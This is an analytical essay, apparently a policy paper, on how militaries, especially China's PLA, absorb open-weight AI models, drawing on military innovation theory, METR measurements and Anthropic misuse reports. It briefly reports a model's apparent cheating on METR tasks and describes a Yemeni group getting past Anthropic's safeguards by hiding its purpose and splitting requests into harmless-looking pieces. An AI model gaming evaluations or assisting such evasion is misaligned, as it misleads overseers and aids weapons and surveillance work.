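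Officers' careers differed even more between Japan and Indonesia. Laksmana found that about half of 684 Japanese generals and admirals had a background in Western studies, and that these officers were significantly more likely to retire with three or four stars. Of 677 Indonesian army generals, only about 16 percent had any American education or training, which had no significant link with a successful career. Indonesian officers valued advanced courses for the political connections they brought, while Japanese academies held competitive examinations in military subjects.

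Japan's leaders had already decided to westernize, so ambitious officers may have studied Western methods because they expected it to help them get promoted. In that case, the training was partly a result of the reform rather than its cause. The comparison also covers only two countries, in different centuries. Still, it suggests that it would be useful to check whether an army's officers are more likely to become generals after taking AI courses.

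A downloaded model comes with instructions for running the software but no advice on how a division should fight with it, so it provides even less guidance than a foreign training mission. An army can also go wrong by copying a stronger army's equipment. Horowitz cites Theo Farrell's research on the Irish army, which imitated more powerful armies after independence even where this did not suit its needs. An army today could buy a showy command center that looks like Maven when a translation tool for its border posts would be more useful.

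### Two decades of helicopters and drones

The US Army had money, drones and early combat success but still failed to reorganize around uncrewed aircraft. In Iraq in 2006, it paired drones with Apache attack helicopters in a unit called Task Force ODIN. The brigade's commander, a colonel, told Steckler that missions succeeded 80 percent of the time when the aircraft worked separately and up to 95 percent when they worked together. The task force used its aircraft according to each mission's needs and constantly modified its hardware and software.

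The army then fitted the idea into its existing way of flying. From 2014 it put Apaches and Shadow reconnaissance drones under one command, partly to replace the scout helicopters it was retiring. It picked the Shadow because crews knew it and an Apache pilot could take control of it. The drone was supposed to find targets for the helicopter. One officer described the aim as giving drone operators "a gun pilot mentality".

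The Shadow drone took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Busy pilots had little attention to spare for a drone that did not connect smoothly to their cockpit. Some units deployed without their Shadows. Infantry brigades had found the same drone valuable for reconnaissance.

The army continued the program until 2025 at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Officers advanced their careers by persisting with it and reporting success, and junior leaders had few ways to say that the pairing did not work. Steckler's squadron won an award as the army's top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the program. In 2016, Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the army's aviation center, argued against buying more drones, saying, "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms."

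This is the account of one former officer, and the Shadow's age explains part of the failure. But the army chose the drone and kept it for a decade, so the weak technology was partly a result of how the army made decisions. An army could treat a language model the same way, by ordering staff officers to use it for briefing slides and then reporting how many had logged in.

### Armies organized against coups

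Some governments deliberately keep their armies from becoming good at fighting. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge argues that rulers who fear a coup adopt policies that waste their armies' potential, because a skilled general with loyal troops could seize the capital.

Her later article, *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge, 2016), compares two ways of running an army. To win conventional wars, governments promote officers on merit, train them realistically in large exercises, let field commanders make decisions and encourage units to share information. To prevent coups, they promote loyal officers and sometimes get rid of those who win battles. They limit exercises and live ammunition, especially near the capital. They make headquarters approve even small decisions, rotate commanders so that none builds a following, and discourage units from talking to each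 other. Officers in such armies learn not to report bad news.

Rulers accept a weaker army because a coup can remove them in a day, whereas they usually have time to recover from a rebellion or a border war. Talmadge predicts which rulers will do this based on how weak their political institutions are and their country's history of conflict between soldiers and politicians, so the prediction does not depend on how the army later performs. Her main test compares North and South Vietnam between 1954 and 1975. The South had American equipment, but its officers overthrew and killed President Ngo Dinh Diem in 1963. The North's ruling party had little to fear from its generals, and its army came close to her model of an army organized for conventional war.

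Autocracies differ widely in their risk of coups. The risk is high under one man or a group of officers, but strong single-party states can be nearly as safe as stable democracies. Talmadge cites China's performance in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962 as examples of such a state fighting well.

Her four areas overlap almost exactly with the changes a military must make for a model to work. Promoting AI specialists means rewarding skill over loyalty. Officers need realistic exercises to learn when a model is wrong, and fast information is useful only if they are allowed to act on it. A president who fears a coup by his colonels would not want them all to share a map like Ukraine's Delta, especially if it showed the position of every loyal battalion. Frightened officers also write false reports, and a model that summarizes those reports will repeat the falsehoods faster and in more polished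 prose.

### Whether distrustful rulers gain more

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz suggested a reason to expect the opposite. Autocrats do not trust their people, so handing some military decisions to algorithms is "inherently attractive" to them. Unlike an officer, software does not build a following among the troops. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* goes further, warning that AI systems loyal to one person could replace soldiers and officials. Goldfarb and Lindsay's reasoning also allows for this, since a ruler who can specify his wishes in advance needs fewer people to interpret them.

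Open-weight models should suit a ruler who fears his own officers. He can run one on computers that his security service guards, where no foreign company can monitor him or cut him off, and fine-tune it to follow the official line. However, he would then have to fear the few engineers who maintain the system instead of many officers, because anyone who can change its instructions could turn it against him.

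A military that wants AI will not necessarily fight better with it. Goldfarb and Lindsay blame Russia's misjudgment of Ukraine in 2022 more on the insularity of its leaders than on the quality of their data, and they expect AI to leave such problems unsolved or make them worse. Russia's leaders hid the true nature of the mission from their troops, for example, and no AI model could have made up for that.

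Whether a coup-fearing regime benefits from a military use of AI probably depends on how many people it must trust to carry it out. A small, closely watched team can run hacking operations, sort intercepted calls or plan missile strikes on power stations. An offensive that combines infantry, armor, artillery and drones depends on hundreds of junior commanders who share information and make their own decisions. Such regimes should therefore gain most in surveillance, cyber operations and long-range attacks, and least in ground combat. Surveillance could also help rulers detect plots, which might make them feel safe enough to let their armies train properly, but it could just as easily help them punish capable officers.

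### Reorganizing during a war

War can force changes that armies avoid in peacetime. In 2024 Ukraine made its specialist drone troops a separate branch of the armed forces, the Unmanned Systems Forces. This gave drone officers their own commander and a path to senior rank outside the infantry and pilot hierarchies. In June 2025 Robert Brovdi took command of the branch. He had been a businessman before the invasion and had built one of the country's best-known drone units, and he would have had little chance of reaching such a post in a peacetime army.

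The new branch came two years into the full-scale war, after volunteers and ordinary brigades had shown what small drones could do, and many brigades kept their own drone units. Its effect is therefore hard to separate from the effects of more drones and more experienced pilots. It probably matters most for preserving what individual units learn, because it can set standards, train people and argue for funding. Task Force ODIN also grew out of a war, but no branch of the US Army had an interest in preserving its methods once it came home.

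Ukrainian units can also reject equipment quickly. One soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That works for cheap drones, but adopting F-16 fighters, which need far more training and support, took Ukraine much longer. The United States agreed to the transfer in May 2023, and the first jets arrived in August 2024. Pilots then needed several more months, with crashes linked to pilot error, before they could fly them consistently. A language model is as easy to replace as a cheap drone, but replacing a command system that thousands of officers rely on is closer to adopting the F-16.

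A ruler who fears his generals may still let his army become more effective if he fears the enemy more. Stalin purged the Soviet officer corps in the late 1930s but moved towards promotion on merit and realistic training once Germany threatened his rule. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge, 2013) describes how Saddam Hussein's army fought poorly for much of the war with Iran, which Iraq had invaded in 1980, and then became quite effective in the later years. Talmadge attributes the improvement to changes Saddam made in how the army promoted, trained and commanded its officers and handled information. He made them after his view of the threats he faced had changed, which took years of fighting.

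## Whether stronger models can replace missing expertise

Horowitz's theory assumes that a military has to master a new technology with the people it already has. Aircraft carriers needed trained deck crews and field telephones needed engineers to lay the wires, and neither technology could supply that expertise. A language model can do some of the skilled work needed to use it. It can write the software that connects it to a database, put years of inconsistent repair records into one format, translate a foreign manual, and answer a staff officer's questions about that manual.

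If models can replace missing experts well enough, publishing one lowers both of the requirements in Horowitz's theory. A state saves the cost of training its own model, and the published model does the work of some of the engineers, analysts and instructors the state lacks. States with the fewest experts might even gain the most, because a hundred artificial software engineers would help an army with three human ones more than an army with three thousand. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the opposite, because they think AI makes skilled people more valuable. The answer may well differ between tasks, and the evidence is strongest for software.

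### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times paid, skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to the agent's results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the agent's time horizon as the task length, measured by how long the professionals take, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

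*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Connecting a supply depot's stock records to a chatbot might take a contractor a few days, so an agent could plausibly do it alone.

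Open-weight models trail further on long tasks than on short ones. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated network that takes 32 steps to break into, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. The model got as far as a hosted model almost seven months older, whereas on short exercises it matched one four months older. In May, Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, reported CAISI's finding that the gap to the best American models was widening. By August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic so much money.

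The doubling time gives a rough idea of what the lag costs:

open model's horizon = hosted model's horizon × 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

If hosted models have a time horizon of 40 hours, open models would have a horizon of about 22 hours if they trail by three months and about 10 hours if they trail by seven. This assumes that open models trail by as much on METR's tasks as they do on other tests. Even a ten-hour horizon would be useful to a headquarters with no programmers.

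For people who already have the skill, the lag also matters less than it seems. In the pilot experiment from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A military team with the older model would still finish the same day. But the experiment measured how much a better model helps with research work, so it is weak evidence of how far a supply clerk would get with either one.

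### What the task lengths leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. METR compares the time people take on them to the time a new hire who does not know the project would need, and it has found that agents do worse when the work is messier or when people judge the result as a whole. Military software is often very messy. An agent may have to work with a thirty-year-old database whose only expert has retired, on a network that blocks the downloads it would normally use.

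Agents also do worse when the task is to decide what is worth doing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Officers who ask a model which of their routines to change are also asking it to decide what is worth doing.

An inexperienced user may not notice when an agent has failed. According to eWeek (2026), METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if the model's apparent cheating counted as failure, and at more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR had people who could spot the cheating. An army that uses an agent because it has no engineers has nobody to inspect the agent's code, and may learn of a fault only when the system breaks.

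### Claude in Yemen, Iran and Mali

The best evidence on what weaker states and armed groups do with AI comes from a hosted model, because developers can observe how people use those. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026.

One group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers while developing a guided rocket and two kinds of longer-range missile. The Houthi movement controls most of northern Yemen, but Anthropic does not say whether the group belonged to it. Members ran several copies of the model at once, dividing coding, research and review among them. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but the group hid its purpose and split the work into pieces that looked harmless. It test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude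 why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service.

An Iran-linked user had Claude collect public information on American warships and personnel in the region and compile it into handbooks for targeting them. Anthropic describes no attack that relied on the handbooks. The same account designed parts of a domestic surveillance system for the Iranian state. Two other units, which Anthropic associates with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies, used 16 accounts between them. One, based in Qom, relied on Claude for its engineering and put at least one spying tool into use. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but helped with many requests for surveillance software.

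The case that best supports the idea that stronger models can replace missing expertise comes from Mali, one of the world's poorest countries. A single consultant, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. A government would once have needed a team of engineers or a foreign contractor to build such a system.

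Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, concludes that a few people can now mount operations that once took large numbers of spies, engineers or hackers. This conclusion fits Mali better than Yemen. Anthropic notes that the weapons developers it found already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. The Yemeni group could run a flight test because it had a rocket, but the test failed despite Claude's help. In Mali, the state could provide access to phone networks and official registries, which no consultant could have arranged alone.

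Anthropic could see the conversations but little of the workshops, and it says its view of the wider Yemeni program was limited. Nobody knows how long the group would have taken without Claude. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, so they do not show how often such projects make progress. Because it sells hosted models, it benefits when customers and governments worry about models that nobody can monitor. Its admission that its own safeguards let much of this work through is easier to trust, because it goes against Anthropic's commercial interest.

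Banning the accounts did not undo the work, and the Yemeni group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude. The Malian system uses models on local machines, so Anthropic stopped the consultant's design work but not the surveillance. Both projects needed the hosted model for the engineering. If an open-weight model can do the same engineering, there is no account to ban, and outsiders may never hear of the project.

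### How open models compare on military tasks

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested how close open models are to that point. In one test, models had to work out from invented social media posts which accounts belonged to the same person. A typical case contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview assessed a case in about 11 minutes. Kimi K3 did about as well as the best hosted models on the easy and medium cases but fell behind on the hard ones.

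Open models were much weaker at writing flight software for a simulated attack drone. Across nine settings, Opus 5's code hit the target on 20 percent of launches and Kimi K3's on 1.6 percent. Even against a parked, brightly colored vehicle, Opus 5's code hit 80 percent of the time and Kimi K3's 15 percent. Moonshot has improved Kimi K3 since its July release, so the current gap may be smaller. The models also worked alone, and a person could have corrected some of their mistakes.

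The scarce skill in cyber operations seems to have changed already. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that technical skill no longer separated the dangerous users from the rest. The dangerous users were better at orchestration, meaning combining the agents' work into a whole operation. This supports the objection, because a group can manage without expert hackers. Organization still matters, but organizing a few agents is far easier than reorganizing an army.

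### What agents do not supply

Faster software work shortens a military project only as far as software was holding it up. Computer engineers have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law. If software and desk work take up a share s of a project's time, and agents do that part k times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Suppose a headquarters would need 24 months to bring a model into use, and agents do the software and desk work ten times as fast. If that work makes up 90 percent of the project, the headquarters finishes in under five months. If it makes up 40 percent, the project still takes more than 15 months, and would take a little over 14 even if the software and desk work were instant. Nobody has measured this share for real military projects. It is probably high for translating intercepts and low for directing a battle.

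The rest of the time goes to work that agents cannot do from a computer, such as live testing. Anthropic's own researchers write that for battlefield engineering "nothing substitutes for testing in hardware." Agents can reduce the number of tests by building better simulations, but a force still needs a range, spare equipment and people who can recover the wreckage. Secure communications need radios in every unit and soldiers who use them properly under fire. Munitions also limit what agents can add, since an army with forty missiles can hit at most forty targets even if an agent ranks a thousand.

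Commanders also have to be willing to act on what the agent produces. The American captain who put off a software update while fighting the Houthis did so despite having a working tool and a well-trained crew. A more capable model might earn more trust over time, but only after a force has seen it succeed on the force's own missions, in exercises or combat.

Defenders of the objection can reply that a model can also advise on doctrine and training. It can draw on the published field manuals of the major armies and run a planning exercise for a brigade staff every week at almost no cost. This would help an army whose leaders want to reform but lack teachers. Meiji Japan had to pay foreign officers for such lessons. But the Indonesian and South Vietnamese armies did not lack advice. A ruler who rotates his commanders to prevent coups has reasons to ignore good advice, and a model cannot remove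 them.

### Which uses change and what would settle the question

The case that stronger models can replace missing expertise is strongest for work done entirely on a computer, such as cyber espionage, translation, sorting intercepted messages, collecting public information on an enemy and domestic surveillance. A state with few engineers could soon do all of these reasonably well with an open-weight model and a small, competent team. These are mostly the uses that take the least work to integrate, so agents make adoption easier where it was already fairly easy.

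Stronger models can partly replace missing expertise in guidance software for drones and missiles. AI agents reduce the need for specialist programmers, which helps most if a force already builds the weapons and can afford to crash them in tests. A force without a workshop or a test range gains little. Stronger models are least able to replace missing expertise in large ground offensives, integrated air defence and battle management, where hundreds of people have to change how they work together.

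There would be clear evidence that stronger models can replace missing expertise if a military with few engineers and no foreign contractors connected an open-weight model to its own radars and air-defence units within a few months, and then shot down a much larger share of incoming drones than before, while neighbours with similar weapons but no model did not improve. Air defence is a useful test because interceptions are easier to count than good decisions, and because success depends on sensors, communications and crews as well as software.

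Smaller signs would probably come first. Weapons teams like the one in Yemen would need fewer failed launches before one succeeded, and METR's staff would start to find some of the models' evaluation designs useful. Small civilian firms without specialist engineers would begin to get open models into working products as often as hosted ones. The 12-point gap in Mozilla's 2026 survey suggests this had not yet happened.

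## China

China needs other countries' open-weight models less than almost any other state, because its own companies publish the best ones. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that most Chinese labs release their weights. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest family on Hugging Face. PLA engineers can download Chinese models like anyone else, and can also contact the companies that made them.

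PLA researchers relied on foreign models at first, as ChatBIT showed. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study of PLA intelligence work written for the security company Recorded Future, found military patent applications from 2024 that mentioned models from Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One team at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology proposed using Llama to process satellite images. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and PLA purchasing notices began naming the company in February. By late May, Haver had counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in military and defence-industry purchasing records, far more than to Qwen or ChatGLM, another Chinese model family. The count includes repeat mentions of the same documents.

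The speed of this switch suggests that a lack of good models had held back some PLA experiments and that Chinese companies then supplied them. A new American open release would add little now, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger than Amazon's Ergo. Hosted American models may be more useful to the PLA. Its researchers have trained systems on answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

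It is much harder to find out what the PLA does with its models, because almost all the public evidence consists of research papers, patents, tenders and contracts. A paper shows only that someone had an idea, and a patent shows that someone worked it out in detail. A tender (a public invitation for companies to bid) shows that a unit wanted to buy something, and a contract shows that a supplier promised to deliver it. To show that the PLA has absorbed a model, outsiders would need to see units using it routinely and doing better in exercises or operations.

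### Papers and patents

In May 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and purchasing records for an article that the Taipei Times carried that October, but could not verify the claim. The comparison is odd, because the planners would have only 17 seconds for each scenario. The system spent about five thousandths of a second on each, enough time for a large server to generate a few words, so ordinary simulation software presumably did most of the scoring.

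Other papers contain technical mistakes. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes one that recommends DeepSeek for drones because it is about an eighth the size of GPT-4. Experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy considered R1 too large for small drones and robots and preferred the "more compact" V3. Both models have 671 billion weights, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Even at half a byte per weight, either would need about 336 GB of memory, some forty times as much as Nvidia's small Jetson board has. The researchers may have been thinking of the much smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

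The most detailed patent comes from a research academy belonging to Norinco, a state-owned arms maker. Its inventors start with ChatGLM and collect five kinds of intelligence: public sources, reports from human agents, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical data on weapons. They turn this material into nine datasets, which they use to build one collection that the system searches when someone asks a question and another that military specialists check before the engineers use it for fine-tuning. The system is meant to help with every stage of intelligence work, from deciding what to look for to evaluating the finished report.

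This design sensibly combines retrieval with fine-tuning, but it depends on intelligence services handing over their secret reports. In November 2023, researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science wrote that their field had too little text for training models and that state secrets were difficult to use. Patenting the design does not solve that problem, and Haver warns that organizations developing or selling such tools have reasons to exaggerate how well the tools work.

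Reuters found that the National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons", a group of Chinese universities with a history of defence research, filed 35 patent applications over two years that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chips and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. The United States banned A100 exports to China in September 2022, but Reuters could not determine whether the researchers had bought theirs before then. The chips in the researchers' laboratories may also differ from those the PLA installs in its own systems.

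### What the PLA asks for

The broadest evidence comes from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a paper from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It is based on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers identified the requests using keywords and a language model, which also translated them into English. They then read a large subset themselves, referring to the Chinese originals.

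The study covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. Many requests were for software that would help commanders make decisions, for example by predicting unrest from news and social media. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted to combine data from satellites, drones and radar to find targets, and many focused on tracking ships and detecting submarines, where the United States has an advantage. The PLA also sought tools for psychological operations, including a library of fake video and audio drawn from material in at least ten languages.

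Probasco and colleagues found that most requests had small budgets and that many allowed only three to six months for delivery. The Chinese military appears to be testing many ideas cheaply and expecting some to fail. The requests do not show whether suppliers delivered working products, and the study does not count how many requests concerned each task. It also leaves out classified purchases, which probably include the most important systems.

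The study's definition of AI includes facial recognition cameras and sonar classification software, so many of these requests have little to do with open-weight language models. One PLA unit asked for software to translate Ukrainian documents, which a downloaded model can do, but software that recognizes American submarines needs recordings of them. Because the PLA emphasizes maritime uses, its own data is more valuable to it than published weights.

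Few PLA tenders name a language model. Jamestown found dozens that asked for DeepSeek over six months in 2025, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices of all kinds every day. Reuters saw a dozen that named DeepSeek and only one that named Qwen, though it could not verify all the tenders Jamestown found. Reuters also found PLA demand for Huawei chips. Jamestown's Sunny Cheung told Reuters that the PLA was increasingly using contractors who claimed to use only Chinese hardware, but Reuters could not confirm this.

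McFaul and Bresnick describe how some units wanted to use DeepSeek. In August 2025, one asked for a system that could translate, answer questions, write documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another wanted to use DeepSeek to command a group of uncrewed vehicles. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province sought a cyber range (a network for practising cyberattack and defence) that would connect to DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

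IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes more recent notices, which two committees of the US House of Representatives published in November 2026. In January the PLA sought servers for a command information system that would run both Qwen and DeepSeek. In May it planned a project in which DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models would write software and build AI agents on an internal network with no internet connection. In July it wanted a system to help doctors write medical records and another cyber range with DeepSeek, again for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

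Reuters' ratio of twelve DeepSeek tenders to one for Qwen is therefore out of date. The PLA now treats Chinese models as interchangeable and asks for several at once, so it depends less on any single company. The May project also suggests that the PLA wants agents to do some of the programming that would otherwise require scarce security-cleared engineers. The notices show more varied demand than in 2025, but they are only requests.

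### The companies that win the contracts

Few militaries can draw on as many software companies as the PLA. Under Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion, the PLA encourages civilian firms to work on defence projects, and its public procurement site shows them what units need. The policy analyst Charles Sun, in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), reports CSET's finding that nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations that won AI-related PLA contracts were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership. Jamestown likewise found that private companies won most contracts for DeepSeek-based tools.

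These figures count each winner once, so a small firm with one contract counts as much as a conglomerate with fifty. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), the source of the 338 figure, concludes that state-owned companies still lead in AI-related defence purchases and that small, new firms face barriers. Many notices accept only companies that have operated for at least three years. The PLA has more suppliers to choose from than it used to, but it is less open to start-ups than Ukraine is.

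Sun argues that open weights help private firms because everyone can have the same model, so contracts go to whoever can adapt and install it fastest. He thinks American export controls add to this advantage because companies that cannot buy Nvidia chips turn to Huawei's, depend more on the state for computing power, and seek military work partly to prove their loyalty. This is plausible, but the evidence for the companies' motives is indirect.

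One beneficiary was Shanxi 100 Trust, a 266-person firm in China's coal region that builds computers with Huawei chips. It won one of the largest PLA contracts related to DeepSeek. Its defence contracts, all for AI hardware, are worth tens of millions of renminbi (several million dollars), according to Jamestown. In February 2026 the PLA's Cyberspace Force, which conducts hacking and signals intelligence, found that the company had submitted falsified bidding documents. The PLA banned it from all military purchasing for a year.

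The fraud shows why contracts are weak evidence of capability. A supplier can promise more than it can build, and a buyer who wants results in three months has little time to check its claims. The ban shows that someone in the PLA checked the paperwork, but outsiders don't know how often such checks fail. The number of contracts therefore probably overstates how much working software the PLA has received.

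The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China say that people associated with a Cyberspace Force bureau made several visits to the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, which develops the GLM models. The committees have "moderate confidence" that this indicates a channel between the bureau and the company, but their published report does not say what the visitors discussed. The committees' chairmen want tighter restrictions on Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress the connection. If the channel exists, the PLA could ask Zhipu's engineers for help that no foreign downloader would get.

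### Looking for systems in use

For some uses there is evidence that goes beyond a tender. The table gives the strongest public example of each.

| Use | Strongest public evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Searching and summarizing public information | The company TRS says it supplied its model to two PLA universities and other defence customers (Haver) | Delivery, on the seller's word |
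| Simulating battles | CSET researchers say PLA personnel already use AI for this (The Decoder, March 2026) | Some use, with the type of AI and the results unknown |
| Combat-support vehicles | Norinco unveiled the P60, a self-driving vehicle powered by DeepSeek, in February 2025 (Taipei Times) | A company's product, not a unit's equipment |
| Cyber attack | Notices for cyber ranges in 2025 and 2026 (McFaul and Bresnick; IANS) | Demand for training systems |
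| Headquarters command | A request for servers in January 2026 (IANS) | Demand |
| Drone swarms | Tenders, and a patent application from Beihang University that uses DeepSeek (Taipei Times) | Demand and design work |

TRS is the best-documented case. The company has for years sold the PLA tools for searching public information, and it built its new model on DeepSeek's. Its 2024 annual report named the PLA's National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology among the customers for this model. It also reported that its public-source intelligence business gained 90 new defence customers that year but earned only 25 million renminbi ($3.4 million). Both named customers are universities, so the sales do not show that field units use the model.

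The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the American think tank Center for a New American Security, concluded that Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning. It also concluded that the PLA had not deployed them widely, because they used too much energy and responded too slowly. Kimi K3.1 Pro and other stronger models have appeared since, but larger models do not solve either problem.

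Chinese police forces are piloting DeepSeek for analyzing case files and video, but Jamestown reports that they use it mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks. This is slower progress than might be expected, since they work in peacetime and collect enormous amounts of surveillance data. The PLA probably uses AI for similar office work. Translation and paperwork need the least integration, and a modest gain there would be hard to see from outside.

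Public evidence shows the PLA experimenting with models across many tasks, with no measured improvement in any of them. But the PLA's secrecy means this doesn't establish that it has failed to absorb a model. The PLA has good reason to hide a system that works, whereas Ukraine advertises its drones to attract foreign money. The projects in public tenders may also be ones the PLA considers unimportant enough to publish.

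### What Chinese researchers doubt

In 2024 Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles about AI and warfare and found that Chinese defence experts expected technical obstacles to hold the PLA back. These included poor military data, inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not trust. Some of the obstacles have since shrunk. In 2023, researchers at the Academy of Military Science complained that no language model existed for their kind of intelligence work. Companies now sell several such models, and any unit with enough chips can run a general model far stronger than those available then.

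Better AI models have not improved the PLA's military data. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in a leading defence journal in August 2026 that the PLA must still collect huge amounts of combat data. The PLA has not fought a recent war, so it cannot collect this data the way Ukraine and Russia do, although watching American ships would help it prepare for a war at sea.

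Testing has also remained weak, at least in the research that Jamestown reviewed. Chinese defence institutes reported that DeepSeek's response times varied, that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and that some studies tested too few cases to support their conclusions. DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. The researchers wanted DeepSeek to pass military-grade tests before anyone relied on it. Publishing these faults makes the Chinese army more likely to fix them.

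Political control is another problem, because Chinese rules require models to follow the Communist Party's ideology. Haver warns that this may give intelligence analysts less objective answers. For example, a model that avoids saying anything unwelcome about Taiwanese public opinion would be a poor guide to how Taiwan would respond to an invasion. The *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, warned of a related danger in June 2026, calling models that alter facts to match their users' biases a "severe threat" (Liu 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*).

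Changing the model would not entirely solve this, because officers who fear punishment may prefer flattering answers. A PLA unit can fine-tune an open model to be blunter, but only if its commander wants blunt advice.

### An army short of trusted commanders

Probasco and colleagues note that the PLA sees decision-support software partly as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps, whose judgment the leadership does not fully trust. This is a risky use of AI in Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, because China's first major war in almost fifty years would offer little relevant data and require many difficult judgments, unlike logistics, which has plenty of data and clear goals.

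Xi Jinping has since removed many of the commanders the software was supposed to help. In January 2026 China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior general on the Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department. Lim (2026) points out in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that they were the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. Five of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 are now gone, leaving only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline officer who has never commanded troops in the field. As of August, nobody had replaced Liu.

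Lim argues that Xi's distrust of his officers is behind both the purges and the PLA's enthusiasm for AI. To see what the PLA says publicly, he searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from 2018 to mid-2026. Between 2018 and 2025, the number of articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513. The number saying that a human commander must have the final say rose from 45 to 153, or from about 5 to 6 percent of the AI coverage.

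Lim counted keywords without interpreting each article, and an official newspaper shows what the institution is willing to publish, not what officers believe. His evidence that Xi wants machines to replace distrusted commanders is mostly circumstantial. The PLA could want both better software and more honest generals. Even if Lim is wrong about Xi's motives, the purges have left fewer experienced people to decide what the software should do and notice when it is wrong.

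The purges could also help. Horowitz expects older militaries to resist innovation, and by his measure the PLA is old, because China last changed regime in 1949 and was not clearly defeated in its brief 1979 war with Vietnam. Removing senior officers might make room for younger ones who understand AI, and many of those removed had been involved in corrupt purchasing. Sun thinks the disruption may favor agile private firms over companies that relied on old connections. The benefit depends on why the younger officers are promoted. If officers conclude that loyalty is safer than competence, they will be less willing to report that an expensive AI system does not work.

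Talmadge counted China among the single-party states whose armies could fight well because their rulers had less to fear from a coup. Xi has removed most of his top commanders, which makes him look more like the personal rulers whose armies she found weaker. The comparison is incomplete, because Xi still lets the PLA hold large exercises, and its corruption is real and something a competent government would also want to fix. Still, an invasion of Taiwan would require ships, aircraft, missiles and landing troops to work together, and many junior commanders to change plans under fire without waiting for permission.

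### China's binding constraint

A lack of model weights is almost certainly not what limits China's military use of AI. The PLA can already name four strong Chinese model families in one notice, so a fifth would add little. It can also draw on more software firms and engineers than nearly any other military. China is therefore a strong test for Ding and Dafoe, who would expect its large civilian AI industry to strengthen its forces over time, even if its command structure is rigid.

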